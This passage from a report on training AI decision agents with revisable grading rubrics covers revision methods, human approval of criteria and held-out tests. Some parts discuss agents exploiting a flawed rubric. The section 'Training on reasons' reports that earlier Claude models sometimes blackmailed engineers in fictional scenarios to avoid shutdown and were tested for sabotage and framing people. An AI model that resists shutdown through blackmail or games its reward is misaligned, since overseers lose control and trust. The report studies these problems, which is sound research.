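3. After eight such comparisons, it merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria for the question.
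4. The grader scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO uses those scores.

One question asked how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric awarded points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers included this and received full marks. One also said that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other added an irrelevant fact about the solubility of the deposit. Comparing them shows that the rubric fails to reward saying that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

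In the recall case, OnlineRubrics could produce the missing criterion on testing by comparing Answers A and B, as Jia and colleagues' judge could. But OnlineRubrics only adds criteria, so the four supplier items would stay, and B would score higher than A only if the new criterion had a weight above 2.

The method has a mathematical motivation. Let *g*<sub>U</sub> be the direction in which training would move the model under a complete rubric, and *g*<sub>R</sub> the direction under the current one. If *w*<sub>I</sub> contains the weights of the missing criteria, the difference between the two directions has an upper limit:

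$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{E\left[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\right]}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the model's answer probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The last term is the total weight of everything the rubric leaves out, so halving that weight halves the largest possible error. The result assumes that every criterion already in the rubric belongs there and has the right weight, so it doesn't cover rubrics with irrelevant items or new criteria that turn out to be wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies for an incomplete objective also include updating it as training proceeds.

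The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics people wrote for each question. The table shows how often judges preferred the trained model's answers on two sets of general requests, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond after separate training on science questions. In the last row, the control is the previous version of the model.

| Criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
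|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did best on most measures, and always did better than criteria drawn from single answers. The size of their advantage over a fixed rubric is less clear. On AlpacaEval it was 8.6 points, but only 2.4 after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. With that correction, a fixed set of general criteria did about as well. On GPQA-Diamond, the advantage was about four of the 198 questions.

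### Keeping some criteria and rotating others

Adding criteria at every step soon produces a long rubric, so Shao and colleagues divide it in two. The criteria from the initial web search stay in use throughout training, while a second group, which they call the active buffer, changes. At each step a model reads all the sampled answers and the searches behind them, then proposes new criteria. Positive criteria reward useful things that some answers contain, and negative ones penalise bad habits, such as copying a source word for word to make citations look accurate.

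The system then discards any buffer criterion on which all the answers score the same and keeps the few whose scores have the highest standard deviation. The buffer therefore changes as the agent's weaknesses change, while the fixed criteria preserve the original requirements.

Ranking criteria by standard deviation can place important but rarely met criteria too low. A yes-or-no criterion has a standard deviation of 0.50 if four of eight answers meet it, but only 0.33 if one does. A formatting criterion that half of the answers meet would therefore outrank a customer-safety criterion that one answer meets, and the safety criterion could be dropped when the buffer is full. For decisions, a developer should first rank criteria by how much they could change the choice.

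Without the changing criteria, the agent's average score over three tests was up to two points lower, and the gap widened as training continued. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average over four tests by 11.7 points, from 53.9 to 65.6. Although the two averages cover different sets of tests, changing the criteria seems to account for a modest part of the gain.

### Grading how a search agent works

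*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is especially relevant to decision quality because it applies revisable criteria to an agent's process. The agents answer questions that require several web searches. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so an agent that searches carefully gets the same reward as one that stumbles on the answer after many detours.

For each question, the system selects the most accurate, second most accurate and least accurate attempts. A model compares them and drafts criteria about the search itself, such as how the agent worded its queries and when it stopped. The system keeps a draft only if those attempts score differently on it and the scores correlate with how correct the answers were. Once enough drafts have accumulated, the model combines recurring ideas into criteria that apply to every question. The system later retires a criterion if it repeatedly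 fails to separate attempts or if its correlation with correct answers becomes too weak.

Only two of the shared criteria are in use at a time, and their scores add slightly to the reward for a correct answer. The table shows average accuracy on four question sets for models of three sizes.

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 55.6 | 56.9 | 60.8 |
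| Plus a fixed rubric for each question | 56.9 | 56.9 | 56.7 |
| Plus new process criteria, discarded after one use | 58.6 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| Plus reusable process criteria (ARBOR) | 59.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |

The reusable criteria did best at every model size. The most frequently used ones were general, such as stopping once the evidence is sufficient, and none mentioned a fact from a particular question. The criteria also provided a training signal in some groups of attempts that would otherwise have all earned the same reward. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7% to 23.4%.

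One limit on applying this to business decisions is that the system needs the correct answer to admit a criterion. A decision to recall a product has no known correct answer, and judging it by its outcome would bring back the luck that decision quality is meant to exclude. Experts could instead choose between pairs of recommendations without seeing the checklist or the outcome, and their choices could replace the correct answers.

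Small groups also make the admission test unreliable. With eight attempts in a group and a required correlation of 0.3, a criterion unrelated to correctness would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by continuing to track the correlation each time a criterion is used. A company that decides on two recalls a year would need years to do the same.

### How much revision itself contributes

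Most of these comparisons change several things at once. *RARE* isolates a single revision in an experiment on writing video scripts. There were three types of video, and all scripts of the same type shared a rubric with six criteria, much as a company might have one checklist for each type of decision. At the first revision, the experimenters made two copies of the partly trained model and continued training one with the original rubric and the other with the revised one, keeping everything else the same. The copy with the revised rubric scored 0.12 points higher out of 100 after five steps and 0.79 points higher after 20.

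The growing gap suggests that the revision helped, although the effect was small and each type of video had only one pair of copies. Over full training runs, revising the shared rubrics raised the average score from 72.8 to 73.9. Revising a separate rubric for each request raised it more, from 72.0 to 75.8. The most successful version replaced saturated criteria with ones that penalised a flaw in the current scripts. Versions that rewarded another good quality instead gained about half as much.

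Revising criteria did not always help. When the experimenters adapted Shao and colleagues' method to script writing, it scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics for each request. Results therefore depend on how a system chooses and replaces criteria, as well as on whether it revises them.

In *METARUBRIC*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a developer could run an adaptive system once and keep the final rubric as a better fixed checklist. Their system alternates between training a model and revising its rubric, mostly on medical questions. The revisions clarify wording and shift weight towards the kinds of criteria the model fails most often. Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh copy of the model on the finished rubric, with no further revision. The table compares the results on hard health conversations and on questions about dental X-rays.

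| Training | HealthBench-Hard | MMOral-OPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Final rubric, used from the start | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| Initial rubric kept throughout, other parts of the method unchanged | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Ordinary GRPO with a fixed grading method | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Full method, with revision during training | 13.02 | 26.35 |

The final rubric recovered only 5.0% of the full method's gain on the first test and 20.7% on the second. It also did slightly worse than the initial rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the sequence of revisions matters, because each one addresses the errors the model is making at that stage. A rubric that fits a well-trained model may emphasize the wrong things for a model early in training. They ran each version only once, so the small differences among the middle rows could be chance. The full method's lead over the final rubric, however, is large.

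So the last version of a checklist from one training run may not be the best starting point for the next agent. If the developer saves every version, with the reason for each change, they can repeat the sequence or test an earlier version.

### When generated criteria make the grader worse

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, found that using a generated rubric can be worse than using none. They asked Qwen3-8B to choose the best of several answers. It was right 57.0% of the time without a rubric and 50.6% when it first wrote one for each question. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was right 68.3% of the time without a rubric and 68.7% with its own. When Qwen3-8B used the stronger model's rubrics, it was right 57.0% of the time, the same as without a rubric.

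Yue and colleagues then had a model classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of them, and criteria that were too rigid or did not fit the answers accounted for 24.1%. The researchers attribute these failures to the rubric writer seeing only the question, and so being unable to tell which differences between the answers will matter.

This objection applies mainly to writing a rubric from the task description. Methods that compare answers avoid this cause, although a weak model could still draw the wrong conclusion from a comparison. The result also conflicts with the benefit Ding found for agents' tasks. Ding's baseline used criteria meant for chat, and its rubrics each covered a whole type of task, whereas the rubrics here each covered one question.

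Yue and colleagues propose a remedy that also suits decisions. A model uses 100 cases with known answers to write several sets of instructions for judging one domain, then tests them on the same cases and keeps the best. The instructions cover what to look for, the order in which to check things, and what to do under particular conditions. With them, Qwen3-8B was right 70.5% of the time on new cases from the same domains, much better than with criteria invented for each question. A new type of decision has no such cases at first, so its generated criteria remain untested until experts have judged some cases.

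### Keeping revisions close to what the principal wants

Revision can also move a rubric away from what the principal (the person or organisation the agent acts for) originally wanted. New criteria come from the agent's answers, so they can describe what the agent already does. If every recent answer about a recall includes a long passage on suppliers, a model might write criteria for a good supplier passage.

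Added criteria can also outweigh the original ones. In the OnlineRubrics experiments, the human-written rubrics for general requests averaged 10.4 criteria. Adding about eight more would make 43% of the criteria new. A developer can limit the influence of new criteria by reserving a fixed share of the points, perhaps 80%, for criteria that a person has approved.

As a safeguard, Shao and colleagues never remove the initial criteria, much like the fixed top requirements of a layered rubric. Fan and Yoon go further and forbid any revision that adds or weakens a requirement. Changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location" is acceptable because it only clarifies the original meaning. Such clarifications can matter a great deal. When Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from 1,000 answers, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for it 82.0% of the time.

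Their rule prevents all drift by barring revisions from adding requirements, but this also means that revisions cannot close a coverage gap. For the recall, their system could sharpen "give the chance of a bad outcome" but could not add a criterion on testing. Such additions are the most useful repairs, so someone has to judge which ones serve the principal's aims.

Records make that judgement easier. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stores a diagnosis of each answer, a summary of each training step and the reason for every change to the rubric. Before changing the rubric again, it looks up recent summaries and similar problems from earlier in training. It can then detect when the same repair has already failed, and is less likely to keep reversing its own changes.

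Wu and colleagues also compared one shared rubric for all questions with a separate rubric for each. The shared rubric scored 35.6 on HealthBench and the separate ones 36.0, while an earlier method with fixed rubrics scored 31.2. The small difference between the shared and separate rubrics suggests a company would lose little by using one list for each decision type. A person can read one shared list and notice that it is drifting, which is hardly possible with thousands of separate ones.

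### Considerations that every answer misses

Like Jia and colleagues' judge, a model that revises criteria by comparing answers is unlikely to notice a consideration that all the answers omit. OnlineRubrics makes this limit explicit by instructing its model not to add criteria from its own knowledge. Liu and colleagues likewise draw no new criteria from a question if the attempts at it were all right or all wrong.

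Collecting more of the agent's own answers reveals a missing point only if the agent sometimes mentions it. Suppose it mentions injuries during the test in 5% of its answers. The chance that none of 16 answers mentions them is then 44%, but over many recall tasks the point would almost certainly appear.

The missing idea has to come from another source. A developer can include an answer from an expert or a different model in each comparison, or give one copy of the agent a relevant accident report and compare its answer with those of the other copies. Shao and colleagues let their rubric writer read what the agent's searches found, which can reveal a fact that the final answers left out. The agent may still miss the idea in its searches if it did not know what to look for.

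### Approving new criteria and recomputing scores

Since each safeguard leaves some risk, the person responsible for the decisions should approve any change in what the checklist rewards. For a recall checklist, this would be the head of product safety rather than the engineer who trains the agent, because the engineer may be tempted to accept a criterion that raises the scores. The following rules are an untested proposal that draws on the systems above.

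| Change | Who approves it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer wording for the same requirement | A reviewer who did not propose it | The grader agrees with experts more often on answers kept aside for this check, and the meaning is the same |
| New specific criterion under an existing general requirement | An expert in that decision type | Experts who have not seen the checklist prefer answers that meet it, and its author has stated when it applies |
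| New or changed general requirement | The person responsible for the decisions | It improves the ranking of answers in several decision types |
| Removal of a criterion, or a lower weight | The person responsible for the decisions | The criterion is irrelevant or harmful; it is not enough that every current answer meets it |

A revision should be tested on a reasonable number of cases. Fan and Yoon accept a new wording if it raises average agreement by more than 0.02 on 20 cases. If just one case changed from complete disagreement to complete agreement, the average would rise by 0.05, so a poor revision could easily pass by chance.

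People cannot review every criterion that a system such as OnlineRubrics produces. Eight new criteria for each of 1,500 questions come to 12,000, and an expert who spent two minutes on each would need 400 hours. If a model first merged them into 20 shared criteria, as Liu and colleagues do with their drafts, the expert could spend 20 minutes on each and finish in less than seven hours. Until the expert has reviewed a proposed criterion, the grader can record verdicts on it without letting them affect the reward.

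The last rule protects saturated criteria, because an agent can stop meeting them once it is no longer rewarded for doing so. *RARE* tested new scripts against the criteria it had replaced. Every script in the original group had fully met those criteria, but 13.4% of new scripts failed to do so halfway through training, and 9.6% failed at the end. Some of this decline is due to chance, since the original groups were selected for their perfect scores. For a requirement such as customer safety, even a small decline would justify keeping the criterion.

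Once a change is approved, some old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. This matters most when GRPO compares a group of answers, which must all be scored with the same version of the checklist. Under the repaired recall checklist, which drops the supplier items and adds the requirement on learning, Answer B scores 7/7 and Answer A scores 6/7. If B kept its old score of 6/10 while A received its new one, training would favour A. *RARE* avoids this by scoring all the answers in the group on the new criteria before it updates the model.

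Adding a criterion that most answers fail will lower the agent's score on a progress chart even if the agent has not changed. The developer can score a saved set of answers under both versions of the checklist to see how much of the difference comes from the new criterion. The same check helps when comparing two agents scored under different versions, or when an agent must reach a minimum score before release.

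Recomputing scores can reuse the verdicts on unchanged criteria. Adding an eleventh criterion to a ten-item checklist requires 10,000 new verdicts for 10,000 saved answers, whereas grading everything again would take 110,000. Changing a criterion's weight requires only arithmetic. Rewording a criterion requires new verdicts on it, even if the author meant to keep its meaning, because the grader may read the new wording differently.

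Correcting old scores does not undo the training that used them, so an agent that spent 1,000 steps learning to add supplier material to recalls will keep adding it. The developer can continue training with the new checklist or return to a version of the agent saved before the habit formed. To find out which works better, the developer can try both for a short period and have experts compare the recommendations without seeing the checklist.

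A company may need to review decisions it made under the old checklist. For example, if applying a new criterion shows that two suppliers depend on the same factory, the company should check its current contracts for the same weakness while it can still change them.

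## Testing a repaired checklist on unseen kinds of decision

Reading a repaired checklist is a poor way to find out whether the repair worked. In *Rubrics on Trial*, researchers had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 rubrics for health questions, then asked two other models whether the original or the altered version was better. These judges chose the original 40% and 15% of the time when they compared the rubric texts, but 91% and 76% of the time when they compared answers written to satisfy each version.

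A checklist meant to cope with unforeseen decisions therefore needs to be tested in the experiment described earlier, which has not yet been done. In that experiment, an agent would face a type of decision that the checklist's authors did not foresee and the agent's training did not cover. The nearest evidence comes from chat, medical and science answers, models that grade text, agents in simulated environments, and one company's work on its models' ethical conduct.

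### Keeping one decision type out

Suppose a company wants an agent to handle six types of decision: choosing suppliers, recalling products, setting prices, hiring contractors, siting factories and settling legal claims. Each round of the test holds out one type, here recalls:

1. Keep every recall case, and every expert comment on recalls, away from the people and models that write the rubrics.
2. Use the other five types to write a fixed checklist and a layered rubric, and to set up an adaptive one.
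3. Train copies of the same agent on those five types, with the same tasks, grader and number of steps for each rubric. Keep one copy untrained.
4. Give all the agents the same recall cases and the same information.
5. Ask experts on recalls to choose the better of two recommendations. As in the comparisons before training, they should not see the rubrics or the outcomes, and they should not know which agent wrote which answer.
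6. Repeat the process with each of the other types held out.

Training results vary from run to run, so each rubric needs several runs in each round. Three runs for each of three rubrics over six rounds comes to 54.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. The repaired recall checklist could not be tested this way on recalls, because its requirement to value what can be learned before an irreversible step came from studying a recall. Its authors would have to delete everything they could trace to that case, or ask people who had never seen it to write a new rubric from the other five types. The agent's underlying model will already have been trained on text about recalls, and nobody can remove that knowledge. The untrained copy shows how well the agent would have done with that knowledge alone.

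An adaptive rubric can generate criteria for recalls from a task description. In this test, those criteria can be used to grade recall answers but not to train the agent. A company that plans to keep training its agent as new kinds of decision arise should also run a second version, training the agent on half of the recall cases with the new criteria and testing it on the other half. This version measures how well the agent learns a new kind of decision from the adaptive rubric, while the main test measures how well it handles one before that training.

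The held-out type of decision also has to differ enough from the types used to repair the checklist. Decisions about different subjects may still be of the same type. SEIPH's questions, for example, ranged from football to film revenues but were all forecasting questions. The inventory of past decisions gives a rough measure of how different the held-out type is. If most of the considerations that settled recalls also settled decisions of the other five types, recalls are a weak test.

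Published work often uses "held-out" in a weaker sense. Jia and colleagues checked their domain-specific principles on held-out data from the same domain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* held out a set of physicians' criteria, which revealed harm that the training rubric's score had not shown, but the questions were still medical. Checks like these can catch an agent that has learned only its rubric, but they don't show how it would handle a new kind of decision.

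### Correct grading and good decisions

The test must measure grading transfer and behaviour transfer separately. Grading transfer means the rubric ranks recall recommendations correctly even though its authors never saw a recall. Behaviour transfer means an agent trained with the rubric on other decisions makes good decisions about recalls. Either can happen without the other, and each combination needs a different response.

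| | The agent decides well on recalls | The agent decides badly on recalls |
|---|---|---|
| **The rubric grades recalls correctly** | Use both, and keep checking a sample | Train the agent on recalls with this rubric |
| **The rubric grades recalls wrongly** | Use the agent, but do not train it on recalls with this rubric | Repair the rubric before training on recalls |

The agent's average rubric score on recalls is not enough to tell these cases apart. Under the original supplier checklist, a developer who looked only at that score would pick an agent that always wrote Answer A (recall now) over one that always wrote Answer B (test first).

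The developer can use the same expert judgements to test both the agent's behaviour and the rubric's grading. For behaviour, the developer counts how often experts prefer the trained agent's recommendation. For grading, the developer scores both recommendations in each pair with the rubric and counts how often the one the experts preferred scores higher, counting ties as half. The developer should use the same pairs for all three rubrics. Some of these pairs should come from trained agents, since a rubric may rank ordinary answers well and still overrate answers from an agent that has learned to exploit it.

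*EvoRubrics* (2026) similarly uses separate tests for a model trained to write rubrics. One test measures how often its rubrics lead a judge to pick the answer that people preferred, across 1,147 pairs. Another puts the rubric into a model's prompt and measures the quality of the answer on HealthBench. A developer could run the prompt test before starting 54 training runs, since it takes less compute. If an agent makes worse recall decisions with the rubric in its prompt, training on that rubric is unlikely to help.

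### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose experts would prefer the agent trained with the layered rubric 60% of the time if they could judge every possible recall. A small sample could easily miss this. To tell a true rate *p*₁ from an even split *p*₀, the usual approximation for the number of comparisons is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = \frac{(1.96\times 0.50 + 0.84\times 0.49)^2}{0.10^2} \approx 194$$

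The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists. Smaller preferences need far more comparisons:

| True preference for one agent | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

These comparisons have to be independent. Two experts who judge the same 97 pairs provide 194 judgements, but much less information than judgements of 194 different pairs would. Pairs on which the experts have no preference do not count, so if they have none on a fifth of the pairs, the developer needs about 243 pairs to get 194 usable comparisons.

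At 20 minutes a pair, 194 comparisons take about 65 hours. A company would want at least three sets of comparisons for each type of decision: the fixed checklist against no training, the layered rubric against the fixed checklist, and the adaptive rubric against the fixed checklist. Six types would require 18 sets and more than 1,100 hours of expert time. With 18 tests at the 5% level, about one would show a difference by chance even if the rubrics were equally good, so a single striking result is worth repeating before anyone acts on it.

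### Why six types are still a small sample

Pooling the six types gives 1,164 comparisons for each pair of agents. That is enough for conclusions about these six types, but the company also wants to know about a seventh that nobody has thought of yet. Decisions of one type resemble each other, so if the layered rubric happens to suit recalls, it will probably win most of the 194 recall comparisons. The company would then learn a lot about recalls from those results, but little about other types.

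A standard correction from survey statistics shows how much this matters. With *k* types, *m* comparisons of each, and a correlation *ρ* between results of the same type, the pooled sample is worth only this many independent comparisons:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose *ρ* is 0.05, a modest value equivalent to the true preference rate varying between types with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The 1,164 comparisons are then only as informative as about 109 independent ones. Adding more recalls or supplier choices barely helps, because comparisons from six types can never be equivalent to more than 6/0.05, or 120, independent ones. Twenty types with 18 comparisons each, only 360 in total, would be equivalent to about 195. Experts' time is therefore better spent on more types than on more cases of each, although every extra type adds another round of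 training.

A simpler check counts each type as a single win or loss. If the two rubrics were equally good, there would be about a 3% chance of either one winning all six types by luck, and about a 22% chance of either one winning at least five. A single loss therefore leaves the general claim open. Even six wins are slightly weaker evidence than they appear, because any two rounds share four of their five training types. The company should report each type separately and look closely at the worst one, since an average can hide a type on which training did serious harm.

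### Evidence that grading carries over

*Auto-Rubric* (2025) tests whether criteria drawn from one kind of material can grade another. The criteria came from people's preferences between ordinary chat answers and included nothing specific to mathematics or programming. On a benchmark of paired answers, they raised a judge's accuracy by 6.6 points on chat, 2.6 on mathematics and 2.1 on programming, but slightly lowered it on one of two sets of safety questions. The criteria still helped with mathematics and programming, but less than half as much as with chat.

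Researchers can also test a grader on criteria it has never seen. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion parameters to rank answers by whatever written principle it received. They wrote 200 principles, used 150 for training and kept 50 for the test. On the unseen principles, the model ordered pairs of answers correctly 81.9% of the time, up from 71.3% before training. When the researchers instead trained it to copy the correct rankings, it scored 62.3%, which was worse than with no training.

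This is early work, and the unseen principles were close to the familiar ones. All 200 concerned the content, structure, tone, logic or style of a text, such as a preference for concise language without jargon. Four language models produced the correct rankings by consensus, and people then checked them. The result suggests that a grader can learn to apply a newly written criterion, which is necessary for both layered and adaptive rubrics. But somebody still has to supply the criterion. Even a grader that followed every principle perfectly would score the two recall answers equally if no principle mentioned learning before acting.

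Models trained to write rubrics have done less well outside familiar material. *Rubrics on Trial* compares three of them with an untrained model that writes a rubric for each question. On one set of chat questions, the trained models' rubrics identified the better answer 65–67% of the time, compared with 63% for the untrained model's. Averaged over nine sets that also covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and safety, the figures were 65–68% for the trained models and 71% for the untrained one. A company that trains a rubric writer on five types of decision should therefore check that the training has not made it worse at writing rubrics for a sixth.

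None of these experiments trained an agent on one type of decision and tested it on another. Ding's work on a generated rubric for software repairs didn't do this either, though the rubric's scores tracked whether the repairs passed their tests.

### Evidence that behaviour carries over

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues, a separate team from ARBOR's, used nearly the same design as the proposed test, but without rubrics. They trained a small agent in one of four simulated environments and tested it in the other three, repeating every experiment three times. The environments were an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, a household and a science laboratory. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed its task.

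In preliminary experiments, as the agents got better in the environment they trained in, they got worse in the others. Training on familiar kinds of decision may likewise make an agent worse at a new kind, even when the reward is correct, so comparing it with an untrained copy is essential. Without that comparison, a developer could blame the rubric for a decline that any narrow training would have caused.

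Similarity between tasks was also a poor predictor of how well training would transfer. The household and the laboratory both involve finding and handling objects, but training on Sokoban prepared agents for the laboratory better than training in the household did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the agent has to process and how much planning the task requires. With only four environments, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, so they tested part of the explanation directly by adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training. This consistently improved performance in the other environments. A developer could try adding irrelevant details to decision cases too, since these are often tidier than a real company's files.

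The health test mentioned earlier, from *Rubrics on Trial*, is more relevant to the question about rubrics. Its three models were trained on about 2,000 general chat requests, and GPT-4.1 graded their answers to difficult health conversations before and after training. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Starting model | Average of five qualities | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
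| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.1 → 27.5 | 19.6 → 21.0 | 10.4 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 → 31.8 | 22.4 → 22.9 | 13.9 → 19.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7 → 37.7 | 33.8 → 34.1 | 23.4 → 26.7 |

The averages rose by two to three points. Rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt, without repeatedly testing each criterion, raised them by only about 0.8 points, so the better rubrics kept their advantage in the new subject. However, accuracy barely improved, while completeness rose by three to five points. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model also gave more complete answers, but judges who did not see the rubric thought the answers had become worse. Nobody had judges compare the answers without the rubric here. Chat and medicine are also more alike in this test than their names suggest, because both involve written replies to people's questions, and general chat probably includes some questions about health.

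Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, also used rubric rewards in training, but scored four of their five tests without a rubric. They generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with five to ten weighted criteria, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 70% of them. The grader could read the source document, but the model could not. They then measured performance at several distances from the training questions:

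| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen questions from the same collection (rubric score) | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GPQA Main (science, multiple choice) | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (harder science, multiple choice) | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |

The model gained 45.6 points on new questions of the kind it had trained on, eight or nine on other science questions, and one to three on mathematics, though the scores are not on a common scale. A developer who had tested only on a random sample of the original questions would have greatly overestimated the gains on other kinds of question. The same grader model scored both the training answers and the answers to unseen questions from the collection, so some of the 45.6-point gain may come from learning what that grader accepts.

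The gains on the other four tests cannot have come from pleasing the grader, since those questions have known answers. But the gains are still uncertain, because Bhattarai and colleagues trained the model only once and the improvement on GPQA-Diamond amounts to 16 of 198 questions. Going from scientific documents to science questions is also a small change, since much the same considerations make a scientific answer good in both. A recall, however, involves considerations that never arise when choosing a supplier.

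### Training on reasons

A test can be misleading when it resembles the training, as work at Anthropic on its Claude models shows. Earlier models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

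| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user on an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

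Training on scenarios like the test eventually reduced misbehaviour on the test, but not in separate automated audits. Training on advice conversations, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model explains what to do and why, matched the test result with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on these conversations also did best in an older version of the audit. The quality of the explanations was critical. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

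The clearest lesson for checklists is that if a developer trains an agent on invented recalls, a good result on similar recalls is little evidence that the agent will handle the next unfamiliar type of decision well. The findings also make it more plausible that an agent can apply the reasons it has learned to more kinds of decision than the correct choices it has learned. For example, an agent deciding on a recall can use what it learned about why a trial order can be worth its cost before signing a contract, but not a habit of recommending trial orders.

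These experiments do not show that a rubric can teach those reasons. Most of them trained the model to imitate well-written examples, which contain the reasoning the developer wants. A rubric reward can only score reasoning the agent has already produced, and an agent could earn points for "explains why" by adding a plausible explanation to a choice it made on other grounds. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects from using the same scenarios in reinforcement learning, but do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward. The advice conversations were also more like the test than their format suggests, since both involve reaching a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. Finally, the experiments measured ethical conduct, which usually requires the model to refuse a tempting action, rather than the quality of a choice among several acceptable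 ones.

A company could test whether studying experts' reasons helps its own agent with an unseen kind of decision by adding another version of the agent to the held-out test. Before rubric training, one copy of the agent would study expert recommendations from the five training types with the reasons written out, and another would study the same recommendations without the reasons. If experts then preferred the first copy's recall decisions, studying the reasons would have helped.

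The developer should also keep at least one decision type in reserve. Once the developer has used the results on recalls to add a criterion, recalls are no longer an unseen type, and the next version of the checklist must be tested on a type that has not been used in any repair.
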